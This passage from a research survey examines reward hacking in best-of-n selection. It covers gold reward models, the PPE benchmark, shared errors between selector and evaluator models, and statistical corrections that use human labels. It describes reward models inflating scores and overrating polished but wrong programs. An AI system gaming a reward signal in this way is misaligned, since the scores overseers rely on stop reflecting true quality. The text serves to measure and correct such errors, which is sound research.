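A simulation could still measure part of the error that a held-out score misses, by training two reward models on the same gold labels, using one to select and the other to evaluate, and checking how much of the selector's inflation remains in the evaluator's score. This would catch errors caused by a shared base model or training method, but not errors in the labels. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment with most of the parts this would need. Its gold model was the human-preference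 reward model from AlpacaFarm, a simulator for research on human feedback, and its selectors came from four random seeds. Overoptimization was worse when the labels were noisy or few, and in some cases the gold score fell as soon as n rose above 1.

#### How recent studies choose a gold model

The gold model is usually a reward model that is larger or better regarded than the selectors. Aouad and colleagues used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward to label up to 300,000 pairs for selectors with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and tested best-of-n up to n = 8,192. In some runs they drew each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the labels. This makes the labels a little more like those from a crowd of annotators, but the noise is independent from pair to pair, so it adds none of the errors that annotators share.

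*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama-based reward model as gold for small language models. For larger ones it used GPT-4.1 Nano, on the grounds that the gold model has to be more capable than the selector. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes training a large gold model on human data. That model gives its verdict without reasoning first, to save computation, although some of the reward models it assesses do reason.

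*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) borrows the economic term "rent" for reward that doesn't reflect quality, and defines it as the selector's score minus the gold score. It estimates rent for best-of-n from pools of 256 answers. A bias that the selector inherits from the gold model doesn't count as rent, because it affects both scores.

Some studies use "gold" in a weaker sense. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) runs best-of-n with n up to 405 and scores the winners with a Mistral-based reward model, which it treats as an approximation of human preference. The selectors were trained on 40,000 pairs from a dataset labelled "UF". The gold model's name suggests it was trained on Unified-Feedback, which is probably the same collection. If so, this gold model is an ordinary held-out reward model with a different base model and overlapping preference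 data. Of the three selectors compared, the standard one gave its own winners the highest scores, but the gold model scored those winners lowest. This is decent evidence that the standard selector has more error that the gold model doesn't share than the other two do, but it doesn't show how good any of the winners were.

### Questions with checkable answers

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that supplies real answers with known correctness. The questions come from five existing tests, which cover general knowledge, competition math, graduate-level science, short Python programs and following precise instructions. Four language models, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, each wrote 32 answers per question, and a program marked every answer right or wrong. The researchers then discarded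 most questions on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were right, leaving 2,555 questions and 81,760 answers.

The filter removes questions on which selection can't help, so gains on PPE are larger than they would be on ordinary prompts. The benchmark also measures only correctness, so a selector's bias toward flattery or lists affects the score only if it leads to wrong answers.

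#### Comparing selector, evaluator and truth

PPE includes scores for the same answers from 14 reward models, one of which is a crude baseline that scores length. Any of the 14 can therefore act as selector and any other as evaluator, which gives 182 ordered pairs on each of the five tests. The answer key makes it possible to measure each evaluator's error.

The scores first need a common scale. Suppose an evaluator gives right answers 3 points more on average than wrong answers to the same question. Dividing its scores by 3 puts them on the scale of the answer key, where a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Now suppose selection raises the share of right answers from 45% to 70%, a true gain of 0.25. If the selector's scaled scores show a gain of 0.75 and the evaluator's show 0.40, the selector inflates the gain by 0.50 and the evaluator by 0.15, so 30% of the selector's inflation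 remains in the evaluator's scores.

Two recent analyses of PPE, *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* from November 2026 and the study by Gui and colleagues from October 2026, check each reward model's selections against the answer key, but neither has one reward model score another's winners. Other studies include only parts of this comparison. Eisenstein and colleagues' grid had no answer key, Kovacs and colleagues had human ratings for only some of the selected translations, and Afrin and Shihab used their checker to test panels as selectors. Doing the full comparison on PPE would require no new model runs and would give the most direct measurement of the surviving share for real reward models.

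#### What the two analyses found

According to the November analysis, with 32 answers per question, a correlation with the truth of up to about 0.954 guarantees nothing about a reward model's selections. The highest correlation among the 14 reward models was 0.473. A reward model with that correlation could in principle choose a wrong answer to every question in PPE, even though every question has right answers available. Best-of-n selects only the top-scored answer, so one badly overrated wrong answer per question is enough to cause this, and it barely changes a correlation that depends on all 32.

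This is a worst case, and real reward models do much better, but it is a good reason not to certify an evaluator by its correlation with labels. The share of right–wrong pairs that a reward model ordered correctly better predicted how much its selections lost. Across the five tests, the median rank agreement (Kendall's τ) with the actual results was 0.86 for this share and 0.64 for the correlation.

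Gui and colleagues also examined the high-scoring wrong programs in the six code-generation failures described earlier, each from a different reward model. These programs looked polished, and compared with other wrong programs they were typically about 13% longer, with three more lines, slightly more likely to run without a syntax error, and more likely to include documentation or surrounding explanation. This pattern held for all six reward models, which come from five model series.

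That pattern suggests that the six models share errors. If a researcher selected programs with one of them and evaluated those programs with another, the evaluator might well overrate the same polished failures. The evidence is indirect, since all six scored the same pool of programs and the researchers compared only general features, so two models could both overrate polished programs and still choose different ones.

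The failures also depended on which language model wrote the programs. The programs that Eurus-7B, one of the six reward models, ranked highest were better than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them but worse than average when Claude 3 Haiku did. The other five showed similar reversals. An evaluator that passes a check on one language model's answers may therefore fail on another's.

Detecting the problem required labels. Gui and colleagues used half the questions to predict where a smaller n would help and the other half to test the predictions. A warning based on the correctness of the top-scored answers ranked a case that needed a smaller n above one that didn't 98% of the time. Ordinary ranking accuracy, which also requires labels, did so 97% of the time. A warning based only on the spread of the selector's scores did so 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. In the six failing cases,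 using the labelled half to choose n raised the share of correct programs in the other half by 9.2 percentage points over best-of-32.

Even a well-regarded reward model can be a poor proxy for correctness on particular tasks. On PPE's programming questions, Skywork's Llama-based 8B reward model, apparently an earlier version of the one used as gold in 2026, scored the correct program above the incorrect one only 52% of the time. Nvidia's 340B Nemotron model did so 49% of the time.

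#### Agreement overall and agreement within a prompt

In Landesberg's test of GPT-5 as a judge, the correlation with the reference labels fell from 0.47 overall to 0.27 within prompts. The gap in usefulness is wider than those numbers suggest. An overall correlation is a sum of two parts, one from differences between prompts and one from differences within them. In Landesberg's data, 26% of the variance in the grades and 19% of the variance in the labels was within prompts, so the part that matters for selection contributes

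0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19) ≈ 0.06

of the 0.47. Almost all the apparent agreement is about which prompts tend to get good answers.

GPT-5 picked the best of four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Ties in its grades hid some of its ability to tell the answers apart. When Landesberg asked GPT-5 to compare two answers directly, it achieved 61% of the best possible gain on a set of 7,000 pairs, up from 21% with separate grades. The set included 500 easy pairs with a deliberately unhelpful answer, which inflate both figures, and direct comparison didn't always help in stricter tests with four answers.

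These numbers have two limitations. The reference labels are scores that came with the dataset, which Landesberg took as given, so they may contain errors. The four answers also came from several set-ups of two Llama models, whereas best-of-n normally draws all its answers from one.

### Human labels on a sample of prompts

Most prompts have no answer key, but a researcher can have people label a small random sample and use those labels to correct the evaluator. Statisticians call the general method prediction-powered inference, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it for judges that give yes-or-no verdicts.

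For each prompt, let g be the gain by the evaluator's scores, from an ordinary answer to the winner, and let t be the same gain by human labels. The evaluator's overstatement on that prompt is g − t. The evaluator scores all N prompts, and people label m of them. Then

corrected gain = (average of g over all N prompts) − (average of g − t over the m labelled prompts).

If the labelled prompts are a random sample, the average of g has the same expected value in both groups, so it cancels and leaves the average of t. The corrected gain is therefore right on average, no matter how biased the evaluator is or which base model or annotators it shares with the selector.

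Suppose the measured gain over 1,000 prompts is 1.87. People label 100 of those prompts and find that the evaluator overstates the gain by 0.60 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0 across prompts. The corrected gain is 1.87 − 0.60 = 1.27. The labels contribute a standard error of 1.0/√100 = 0.10. The evaluator's scores for the 1,000 prompts contribute about 0.03, so the total is still about 0.10, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 1.06 to 1.48.

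This rules out the earlier case without shared error, in which the same scores corresponded to a true gain of 1.87. Even 25 labelled prompts would usually have been enough to detect a problem, since their standard error of 0.20 is a third of the overstatement.

The example assumes that people can grade answers in the evaluator's units. A label carries less information if it is only one person's choice between the winner and an ordinary answer. A gain of 1.27 points corresponds to people choosing the winner about 78% of the time. With 100 such choices, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, which is equivalent to roughly 0.25 points of gain.

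#### Winners and ordinary answers both need labels

A gain is a difference, so the correction has to cover both ends of it. Suppose evaluator and raters both use a ten-point scale.

| | Evaluator | People | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners | 7.87 | 6.67 | 1.20 |
| Ordinary answers | 6.00 | 5.40 | 0.60 |
| Gain | 1.87 | 1.27 | 0.60 |

Labelling only the winners would show an overstatement of 1.20. Subtracting all of it would put the gain at 0.67, which is too low because half of the overstatement comes from the evaluator overrating every answer. Labelling only ordinary answers would reveal that shared error but miss the extra overrating of winners that selection causes. Schweisthal and colleagues' method needs labels only on ordinary answers, but it has to give a few of them enormous weight. Asking a rater to compare the winner with an ordinary answer accounts for both errors.

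The correction also applies only to the selector, evaluator and value of n for which it was measured. Because the overstatement grows with n, a correction measured at n = 16 would be too large at n = 4 and too small at n = 32.

Random noise in the labels widens the interval but doesn't shift it. The correction tolerates this noise better than a covariance audit with a single anchor does. Biases that the raters share with the evaluator do shift the result, because the raters then approve the winners that the evaluator overrates.

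#### How many labels an evaluator can save

The average of t over the 100 labelled prompts already estimates the true gain without using the evaluator. In the normal example, the true gain has a standard deviation of about 0.8 across prompts, so this average has a standard error of 0.08, compared with 0.10 for the corrected gain. Subtracting the overstatement in full makes the estimate slightly worse here because the evaluator's errors vary more than the true gain does.

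A weight w fixes this:

estimate = (average of t on labelled prompts) + w × (average of g on all prompts − average of g on labelled prompts).

With w = 1 this is the corrected gain above, and with w = 0 it ignores the evaluator. The best weight is the covariance of g and t across prompts divided by the variance of g. With that weight and an unlimited supply of unlabelled prompts, m labels are worth

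m / (1 − r²)

labels on their own, where r is the correlation between g and t across prompts. In the normal example r is about 0.53 and the best weight is about 0.39. However many prompts the evaluator scores, 100 labels are then worth at most about 140. Doubling their value would take a correlation of 0.71, and multiplying it by ten would take 0.95.

The limit is stricter for a judge that marks answers right or wrong and is no more reliable than the model it grades. Suppose the model is right on 80% of questions and the judge's verdicts are also right 80% of the time. In the most useful case, the judge accepts 60 answers out of 100, all of them right, and rejects 40, of which 20 are right. The accepted answers then need no labels, but a rejected answer is equally likely to be right or wrong. Comparing the variances shows that 100 labels plus unlimited verdicts are as informative as 160 labels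 alone. More generally, if the model is right on a share a of the questions, with a above one half, and the judge is more likely to accept right answers than wrong ones, the labels are worth at most 2a times their number. Such a judge always saves less than half the labels, and a researcher who is grading the strongest model available is unlikely to have a better one.
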